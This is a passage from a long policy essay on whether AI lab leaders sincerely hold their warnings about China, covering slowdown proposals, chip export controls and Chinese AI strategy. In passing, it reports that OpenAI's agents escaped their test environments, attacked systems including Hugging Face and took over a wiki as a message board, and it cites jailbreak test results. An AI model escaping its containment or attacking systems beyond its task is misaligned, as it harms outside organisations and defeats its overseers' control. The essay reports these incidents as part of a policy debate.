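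Signing doesn't show that OpenAI's talk of security is a sales technique, because a company that believed democracies need the best AI would have had reason to fill the gap, and so would one that wanted the money. OpenAI also wasn't unusual in working for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's close relationships with Google and xAI too, and with Anthropic before their break.

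### Google, Microsoft and Meta

None of the three larger companies is known to have given up significant AI revenue because of its view of China. Google came closest in 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine after hackers in China attacked the company, and so lost most of its business in what became the world's largest internet market. By 2018 it was working on another censored search engine for China, a project that staff protests helped to end. The 2010 decision is almost no evidence of what Hassabis thinks, because it was about censorship and security, and different people ran the company then.

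Microsoft has kept its Chinese business, including the sale of OpenAI's models, so Smith's warnings about Chinese suppliers have so far cost the company nothing. Leaving China altogether would cost it about 1.5 per cent of its revenue, a smaller share than Anthropic says it gave up. Microsoft isn't being inconsistent, because it has never claimed, as Anthropic does, that selling to Chinese companies is dangerous.

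A sacrifice would hurt Meta much more. Losing 4 to 6 per cent of its revenue, a share similar to Anthropic's loss, would cost it $7 billion to $10 billion a year, about half of what Chinese advertisers pay it. But advertisements for cheap dresses give the Chinese army no new abilities, so a sincere China hawk could sell them without being inconsistent.

These companies may have turned down Chinese deals that nobody has heard about. They also had fewer chances than Anthropic to give up Chinese business publicly, because China had already blocked most of what Google and Meta would have sold there. Their lack of a visible sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that their leaders don't believe their warnings, and lowers the probability that they do by perhaps two or three percentage points. Anthropic could afford to refuse Chinese-owned customers partly because it was young and had never depended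 on them.

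## What happened to the China argument when the leaders called for a slowdown?

Anthropic lost customers and contracts over its refusals, but they didn't slow its work on better models. Slowing that work is a much bigger demand on a frontier lab, and for years the usual objection was that China would catch up. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both asked for more caution, one day apart. They wanted what is now called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Both had warned about China, so each had to revise the warning, drop it, or find a way to slow down without losing America's lead.

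The leaders' calls for a slowdown are an unusually good test of whether they believed their warnings about China. A leader who really thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster should still worry about it after AI has become dangerous in other ways, and should explain why a slowdown wouldn't hand China the lead. If the warning was only a way to get favours, the leader can drop it when a different argument works better. The test is imperfect because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Trump was preparing to receive Xi Jinping, either of which could also have affected what the leaders said.

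### Amodei's plan and its limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

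The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
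3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei argues that China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

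Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's lead in AI research at only a few months. If that is right, then by Amodei's own rule the United States can't take the time he wants unless China agrees to slow down or something else slows it.

Chip controls could give American labs more time for caution by slowing China's progress. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American labs are six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. The Americans can then spend up to six months on caution before China catches up. If a chip shortage slows China by a quarter, Chinese labs make only eighteen months' worth of progress over two years. The American lead grows to twelve months, which doubles the time available for caution.

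Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to prevent smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He asked for action on distillation and better security at the labs as well. He believed these measures together could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

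Parrack's estimates give the plan some support. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. A lab with that advantage could give up some speed for safety and still keep pace. Parrack also considers what happens if the export controls fail. The Americans would have slowed down while losing the advantage that was supposed to let them do so without falling behind.

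### An old demand with a new purpose

Amodei kept his argument about China largely unchanged. He had already told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, separated from autocracies by export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was asking for tighter controls and warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation.

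He also maintained his position on China when a softer one would have been more convenient. About a week before Xi arrived in Washington, he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China", Shultz reports. But some in the administration shared his concerns. In the essay he agreed with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, about the danger of a Chinese lead. Several federal agencies had also just issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

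He wrote that he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, so they would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Since China wasn't the reason he gave, he had less to take back.

The demand for chip controls has continued even as the reasons for it have changed, which should make a sceptic suspicious. When DeepSeek came close to American models in January 2025, Amodei called the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. The controls were then meant to help democracies pull ahead, but by September 2026 they were meant to help democracies slow down. The two reasons are logically consistent, since a lead can be used either to move faster or to improve safety. But someone who had chosen the policy first and looked for reasons afterwards would also have kept supporting it.

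### What Part 2 says about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a federal law on frontier AI, including mandatory testing and a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab can use a much stronger model to improve the next one. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

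The wording of the third step changed between September and November. In September he wanted democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. In November he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing. He was slightly more supportive of talking to China after the president had done so, but he supported restrictions on chip exports as firmly as before.

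In Part 2, Amodei treats China mostly as an objection to answer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his answer as saying that there are other ways to restrain China, that its progress has to be weighed against safety, and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked for three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), so the essay seeks limits on labs like Anthropic as well as on their Chinese competitors.

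*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) criticizes Amodei for mentioning international coordination only "sparingly". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. The two men disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe, which matters because chip controls might give America an extra year or two for that work but almost certainly not ten.

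Anthropic also took some steps alone, but gave up little by doing so. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Shareholders seemed untroubled, with the shares up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

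### Would the plan protect the companies in front?

Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing its stock market listing and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. A slowdown among American labs could keep them in roughly their current order, and chip controls would make it harder for Chinese labs to use the time to catch up. Amodei was open about this, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

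The word "lead" is vague, which makes this problem worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities count, by how much, and for how long, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots or factories. If nobody can measure the lead, a lab that would rather not slow down can always say the lead is too short.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some basis, because a rich company can pay for testing and audits more easily than a start-up can. But two of Amodei's other proposals would be strange for a company trying to capture its regulator. He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he didn't want compliance to protect a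 company from lawsuits. Amodei still cited China, but he was asking for nearly the opposite of OpenAI's 2025 submission, which had cited China as a reason to override state laws.

It is also unclear whether the leading lab would gain from a slowdown. If AI is speeding up AI research, the lab with the best model may expect to pull further ahead, in which case it would lose more than its rivals by waiting. But if it expects them to catch up, it would benefit greatly from a slowdown. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic expected its rivals to fall behind or catch up in September.

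### Altman's one-page agreement

Altman gave an interview to Fortune on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so he wasn't responding to it. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* that the interviewer, not Altman, brought up China, asking whether the industry's talk of slowing down extended to the contest with that country. Altman answered that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they could agree on something that ought to be easy.

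He thought the agreement could fit on one page. It would set rules for developing, testing and monitoring AI, and developers would have to meet them before going further. The two countries, or some international body, would check that both followed the rules and that neither gained too much power. A ban on recursive self-improvement would probably not be enough on its own.

Altman's argument changed in substance. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In 2026 he described two countries that each feared the other would reach superintelligence first, and said neither should risk losing control of AI "in the race to beat the other country". He was still concerned about one country getting too far ahead, but he now proposed rules for both, and his proposal did not distinguish between democracy and dictatorship.

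He had good reasons to change his mind about the danger. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer, broke into Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. As its chief executive, he could hardly avoid thinking about loss of control. He could also expect politicians to restrict OpenAI, and rules that applied to every lab, including the Chinese ones, would hurt it less than rules for OpenAI alone.

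The timing was also good for pleasing Trump, who has often said that he deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. He was about to host Xi, and the two had already agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese official in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Within days, Altman was reportedly on the guest list for the state dinner.

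### The summit and the week after it

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, with AI safeguards on the agenda alongside trade and the war in Iran, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). Two days later the governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs. The channel is much less than Altman had asked for, because it helps after something goes wrong and doesn't require anyone to test a model first.

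Trump then went back to urging the industry on. On 29 September he gathered technology leaders at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." He and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), so if Altman proposed a pact because the president seemed to want one, that reason held for about three weeks.

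On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). If only American labs agreed, Chinese labs could pass each limit first, so OpenAI now has the problem Amodei tried to solve with chip controls.

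The proposal sounds quite like Brockman's 2018 "better red than dead" email to Musk, and much less like the warnings from Leading the Future, the political network he backed, that state safety laws would help China. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may think that labs should agree on limits among themselves and that state legislators should not be involved. That second position would be consistent, and it would suit OpenAI.

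### Critics in Beijing and Washington

Some reports made the Chinese government's reaction to Amodei seem more direct than it was. Stan wrote that the commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay proof of American "technological hegemony". But the ministry made that remark on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, in response to the federal advisory on distillation. The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it.

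The researchers quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) were responding to the essay itself. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and chose people who would criticize Amodei, but their arguments can be judged separately from that:

- Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to want China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.
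- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who runs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations. This makes it more important to policymakers, raises barriers to competitors and increases its valuation.

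The contradiction Xiang points to isn't strict, since the United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms limits with it. But Beijing has little reason to slow its labs for someone who openly hopes to use the time to get further ahead. Altman's version at least offers China something, because it is meant to leave neither side at a disadvantage.

Liu's argument applies to every lab and doesn't depend on whether its leader is sincere. It is also hard to test, since it would explain almost any serious statement about AI. In the United States, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The accusation goes too far, because in July Amodei had declined to support a blanket ban on open-weight models.

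Other critics thought Amodei was too soft. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had been posting that week about winning the AI race. Leavy and the Chinese researchers disagree about whom the plan would help, and either could be right. China gains if American labs slow down and the chip controls leak, but it loses if the controls hold and the slowdown never happens. The Chinese researchers probably have more to worry about than Leavy does, because Washington could tighten chip controls by itself, while a slowdown needs several competitors to agree.

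### Which explanation fits each leader?

| | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Fits well: he kept the warning and gave a rule for combining it with a slowdown | Possible: his own company's agents had shown him a new danger |
| Pretence | Fits poorly: a gentler line would have been easier just before Xi's visit | Fits fairly well: he was stern about China in a stern Washington, then conciliatory before a summit |
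| Motivated belief | Fits well: new events keep leading him back to controls that hurt his competitors | Fits well, if he sincerely takes on the hopes of the people he deals with |
| Selection | Fits the continuity, but he was already running Anthropic in the earliest of these statements | Fits poorly: he has changed his message too often |

The two essays make it somewhat less likely that Amodei is pretending. A reader who put the probability of conviction, as against pretence, at just under 70 per cent after the ban on Chinese-owned customers and the campaign against chip sales might now put it at 75. The essays barely help to distinguish conviction from motivated belief, because Amodei has not yet had to choose between slowing down and keeping chips from China. Beijing could force that choice by offering to accept inspections of its labs in exchange for chips. If he refused to consider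 the offer, motivated belief would become more likely, though he could reasonably doubt that China would honour the agreement.

Altman's proposals should barely change a reader's view of whether he is sincere. He could have suggested a pact with China that September because his own company's accidents frightened him, or because he knew what the president was hoping for. The November proposal is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because Altman was still asking for limits after Trump had lost interest in working with China on safety. That suggests his fear of losing control of AI isn't just something he says to please the White House. We learn less from it about his fear of China, which he had set aside very easily.

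Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but he had warned about China so rarely that he had little to revise.

There is some evidence that employees who can't accept the race leave the labs while those who can accept it stay. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the two companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that many of his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but he stayed at the company. If this continues, the labs will keep finding staff who sincerely think that somebody responsible has to stay ahead.

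## Does the motive matter if the warning about China is right?

The staff who stay at the labs may sincerely believe that somebody responsible has to stay ahead of China and still be wrong. But showing that Altman or Amodei benefits from a claim about China doesn't refute it. A roofer who says your roof leaks will make money if you believe him, but his profit is irrelevant if you can climb up and see the hole.

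The roofer's motive matters more if you can't inspect the roof and have to rely on his word. It also matters if he is right about the leak but recommends a new roof when a patch would do, or if he won't discuss why the ceiling is dry after a week of rain.

Frontier labs often ask to be trusted without proof, because they know things about their unreleased models and their own security that outsiders can't check. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a good reason to check whatever can be checked, though it doesn't show that the labs are exaggerating.

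### Anthropic's case for staying ahead

The fullest version of the warning is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper that came out in May while Trump was in Beijing. It describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a data center". In one, American labs are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and Beijing puts AI to work in its economy and army faster than Washington does. The argument for aiming at the first world goes roughly like this:

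1. Compute matters more than any other ingredient. It trains better models, and it also lets researchers run the experiments that lead to better methods.
2. China can't make enough of it. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.
3. Chinese labs are nevertheless only several months behind. They have excellent researchers, but they also use smuggled chips, rent American chips in other countries and distil American models.
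4. If Washington tightened the controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, according to a study that Anthropic cites. A lead of 12 to 24 months might then be possible.
5. AI increasingly helps to build the next AI, so a lead gained now could keep growing.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the lead matters, the first of which is repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce their rules, which has limited how much they can do. Powerful AI might remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

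The second reason is military. Anthropic says the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". It also cites Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build such a model, the Communist Party would have had it before anyone else.

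The third reason is that a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When the American government tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, and American models with 8 per cent.

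An outsider doesn't have to trust Anthropic equally on all of this. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | How much Anthropic's motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| China makes far less computing power than the US and its allies | Compare factories, production plans and imports | Little |
| Chinese labs copy American models on a large scale | Only in part, because the account records are private | A good deal |
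| Transformative AI will exist by 2028 | Follow the public models; the strongest ones may be unreleased | A good deal |
| Armies can use new AI within weeks | Study past technologies and current wars | Little |
| The Chinese government wants to lead in AI | Read its plans and follow its spending, though some plans may be secret | Little |

The compute argument has held up fairly well since May. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips abroad, which was one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI had since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that its major releases could take more than a year each instead of six months. Moonshot may be exaggerating because it wants the rule lifted, but the delay at Z.AI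 is what we would expect if Anthropic's argument is right.

Anthropic itself judges some claims by motive. It sensibly dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, because they are probably trying to influence American policy. But it accepts the word of Chinese executives who say they badly need American chips, and who also have something to gain from saying so.

Anthropic's motive matters most in its choice of remedies. In its paper, it names four "fronts" of the competition: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It calls resilience important but says it won't focus on it. It asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and help in exporting American AI. The first two would hold back Anthropic's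 competitors, and the third would bring it customers. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example, might do as much for resilience, but it would bring Anthropic no revenue. A reader could accept everything Anthropic says about the Communist Party and still want different remedies. Anthropic's focus may also reflect its expertise, since it buys enormous numbers of chips and probably knows more about them than about unemployment.

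### Is China trying to win?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has written that a race for decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction" (quoted in Transformer). He says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (also quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that American companies were racing one another to build it.

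China's published plans support this. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is hardly a crash programme. Nor has the government gathered the country's compute in one place, as a state AGI project would probably require. (Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent.)

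The government's priorities looked much the same in late 2026. In October the industry ministry set targets for 2028, including AI development platforms in more than 20,000 software companies, according to *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). On 1 December Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that the state planning commission would give priority to uses such as mining and disaster response. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the country is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who care most about widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

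However, official plans are also easy to fake. A government secretly racing to AGI would have every reason to publish documents about mines. Spending is better evidence because it is harder to fake and mistakes cost money.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, forecasts that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). That is still only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic report between them, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026).

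These comparisons may make China look weaker than it is. Goldman Sachs, in a note carried by Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, argues that Chinese data centres are much cheaper to build and that the state pays for a large share of AI investment. By mid-2025, Chinese data centres had 60 per cent of the capacity of American ones, though a data centre with weaker chips does less computing. The government plans to put 2 trillion yuan, about $300 billion, into computing networks between 2026 and 2030.

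Some Chinese labs want more than factory software. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI. In October InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $11.9 billion, that ByteDance had agreed a loan of $29.6 billion and that Alibaba had sold $10.2 billion of shares. But Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that only one or two Chinese labs share Silicon Valley's outlook.

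China may be spending less because its leaders don't want an AGI race, or because its labs lack the money or chips for one. The second possibility partly supports Anthropic. If DeepSeek wants to build AGI but lacks the chips, export controls are part of the reason there is no close race, and relaxing them could start one. But Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects shortages of money to matter more than shortages of chips in the long run. The Chinese government could provide much of the missing money if it thought AGI would decide the country's survival. It hasn't so far, which is the best evidence that its leaders don't see AGI as Washington's hawks do.

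This evidence counts heavily against Altman's 2017 claim to intelligence officials that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI. It counts less against Anthropic's paper, because a government doesn't have to aim at superintelligence to misuse a powerful model that one of its companies builds. The urgency of the warning is more doubtful, because a rival that is mainly installing AI in factories leaves the United States more time to be careful than one that is about to race to build superintelligence.

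It is also unclear how decisive a lead would be. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably follow closely, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be useful for safety work, as Amodei says, but American labs would have to exploit it very quickly to secure lasting dominance.

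### Ding's reply from the history of electricity

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared the company to a church and listed seven assumptions he thought it had failed to justify. The most important is that armies can use new AI within weeks.

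Ding studies how countries adopt general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually change almost every industry. He found that they spread slowly, in armies as well as economies. Electricity took decades to change the balance of military power, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Organizations have to change how they work before a new technology is much use to them. Ding's recent example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely with AI-written code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up that code. An army would have to change the work of far more people.

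He also doubts that China would use AI better than the United States if both had equally good systems. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers, and by his measure the Chinese army uses civilian technology less efficiently than the American army. This "diffusion deficit" is also a reason for caution about Xinhua's figure that AI has reached more than 80 per cent of key industries, because a country can prioritise adoption and still do it badly.

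The disagreement about speed matters because the controls can look wise or foolish depending on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens by 2028, slowing China for two years could be very valuable. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have given it a reason to hurry.

One of Ding's jokes is less fair. He jokes that transformative AI is always two years away, because Amodei predicted in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027 and Anthropic now says 2028. But Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. AI has also advanced very quickly since Ding's article was published. A reader commented that Ding had not taken seriously how much AI might improve in a short time, or that it might improve itself. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to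 improve itself.

Ding's argument is about how quickly people put inventions to use, so fast progress in the laboratory doesn't by itself refute it. His history is probably a better guide to armies than to computer security. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. They didn't need decades to reorganize first. Ding answers that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He could be right, but it would still matter who had the model first.

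Ding also has a stake, since his book argues that new technologies spread slowly. His evidence deserves the same treatment as Anthropic's, because readers can check it whatever they think of his motives. But they may have trouble finding qualified people to do the checking. Ding complains that many of the experts who could have criticized the paper already work for Anthropic or hope to.

### Have the companies answered their critics?

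Anthropic has responded to some objections, whether or not it had these particular critics in mind. In January 2025 Amodei suggested that a temporary American lead might become durable. In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line and describes a continuing contest instead. It accepts that having the best models isn't enough if another country makes better use of them. It also answers two common arguments against chip controls:

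- Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on this years before the controls, without catching up.
- Critics say scarcity forces Chinese engineers to find cleverer methods. Anthropic replies that finding those methods takes compute too.

Anthropic engages with the other side here more than Ding gives it credit for, but none of its concessions changes the policy it wants. It wants to restrict China's access to chips whether China pursues frontier AI or concentrates on putting ordinary AI into factories, which Anthropic treats as another contest democracies could lose. It cites the AI+ Initiative as evidence of Chinese ambition but doesn't discuss why a government bent on AGI would leave AGI out of the initiative.

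Amodei repeated the military claim in September. According to Bauschard, he wrote that a lead in AI would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China but finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated", since drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. Amodei added that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", even though the same essay gave accidents at American labs as a reason to slow down.

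Graylin disputes a related claim, that slowing down is pointless because China won't slow down. He says Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release and that Chinese labs are liable for harm their models cause. Some of those checks are for political content, so his account is compatible with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese labs publish few tests for catastrophic risks. But it weakens the argument that regulation would give China the lead, which OpenAI made against state laws in 2025.

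Altman's September proposal for common rules with China is much closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wanted. But he offered no new evidence about Beijing's intentions, so the change doesn't show that his views respond to evidence.

Nvidia's argument that restrictions drive Chinese companies to Chinese chips seems to be partly right. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers after the November rule. It also cites executives and analysts who think this could slow Chinese AI down, which is what Anthropic wants, and each company emphasizes the effect that suits it.

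Graylin describes a model that a Chinese food delivery company trained entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips, and he puts it only a few months behind the American frontier. This is a harder case for Anthropic, which wrote in May that little evidence suggested Chinese chips would challenge American leadership. If more such models appear, and their makers didn't rely on copying, Anthropic should become less confident that controls can produce a two-year lead. Saying so would mean giving up its main argument for the policy, so it would be strong evidence that the company bases its position on the facts.

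### Can the warning create the race?

Some warnings can help cause what they warn about. If enough depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could similarly encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. More recently, a group of British experts wrote that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

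With AI, this could happen without anyone on either side lying. American companies say that China is racing to AGI, and Washington responds by restricting chips and speeding up American labs. Chinese leaders, who had been thinking about factories, see the world's strongest power trying to get a decisive technology and keep it from them, so they decide they need it too. American companies can then point to a real Chinese programme.

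There are small signs of this already. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. Anyone in Beijing looking for proof that the United States was racing could now cite an official American document. The following summer, while experts were meeting in Shanghai, the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended the meeting, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

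A race could be dangerous even if the hawks are right about what AI can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the hawks' assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. Bauschard makes the same point about the large lead Amodei wants, which could look to Beijing like "a closing window". Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

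Anthropic could reply that China's government doesn't base its strategy on American essays. In 2017, China announced its goal of leading the world in AI. It also began investing heavily in chips before Washington restricted them. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that the idea of a race is more "baked into the dynamic" in China, while Americans use it more to justify policies after the fact. If he is right, American companies can't create the race by talking about it, though they may still make it worse.

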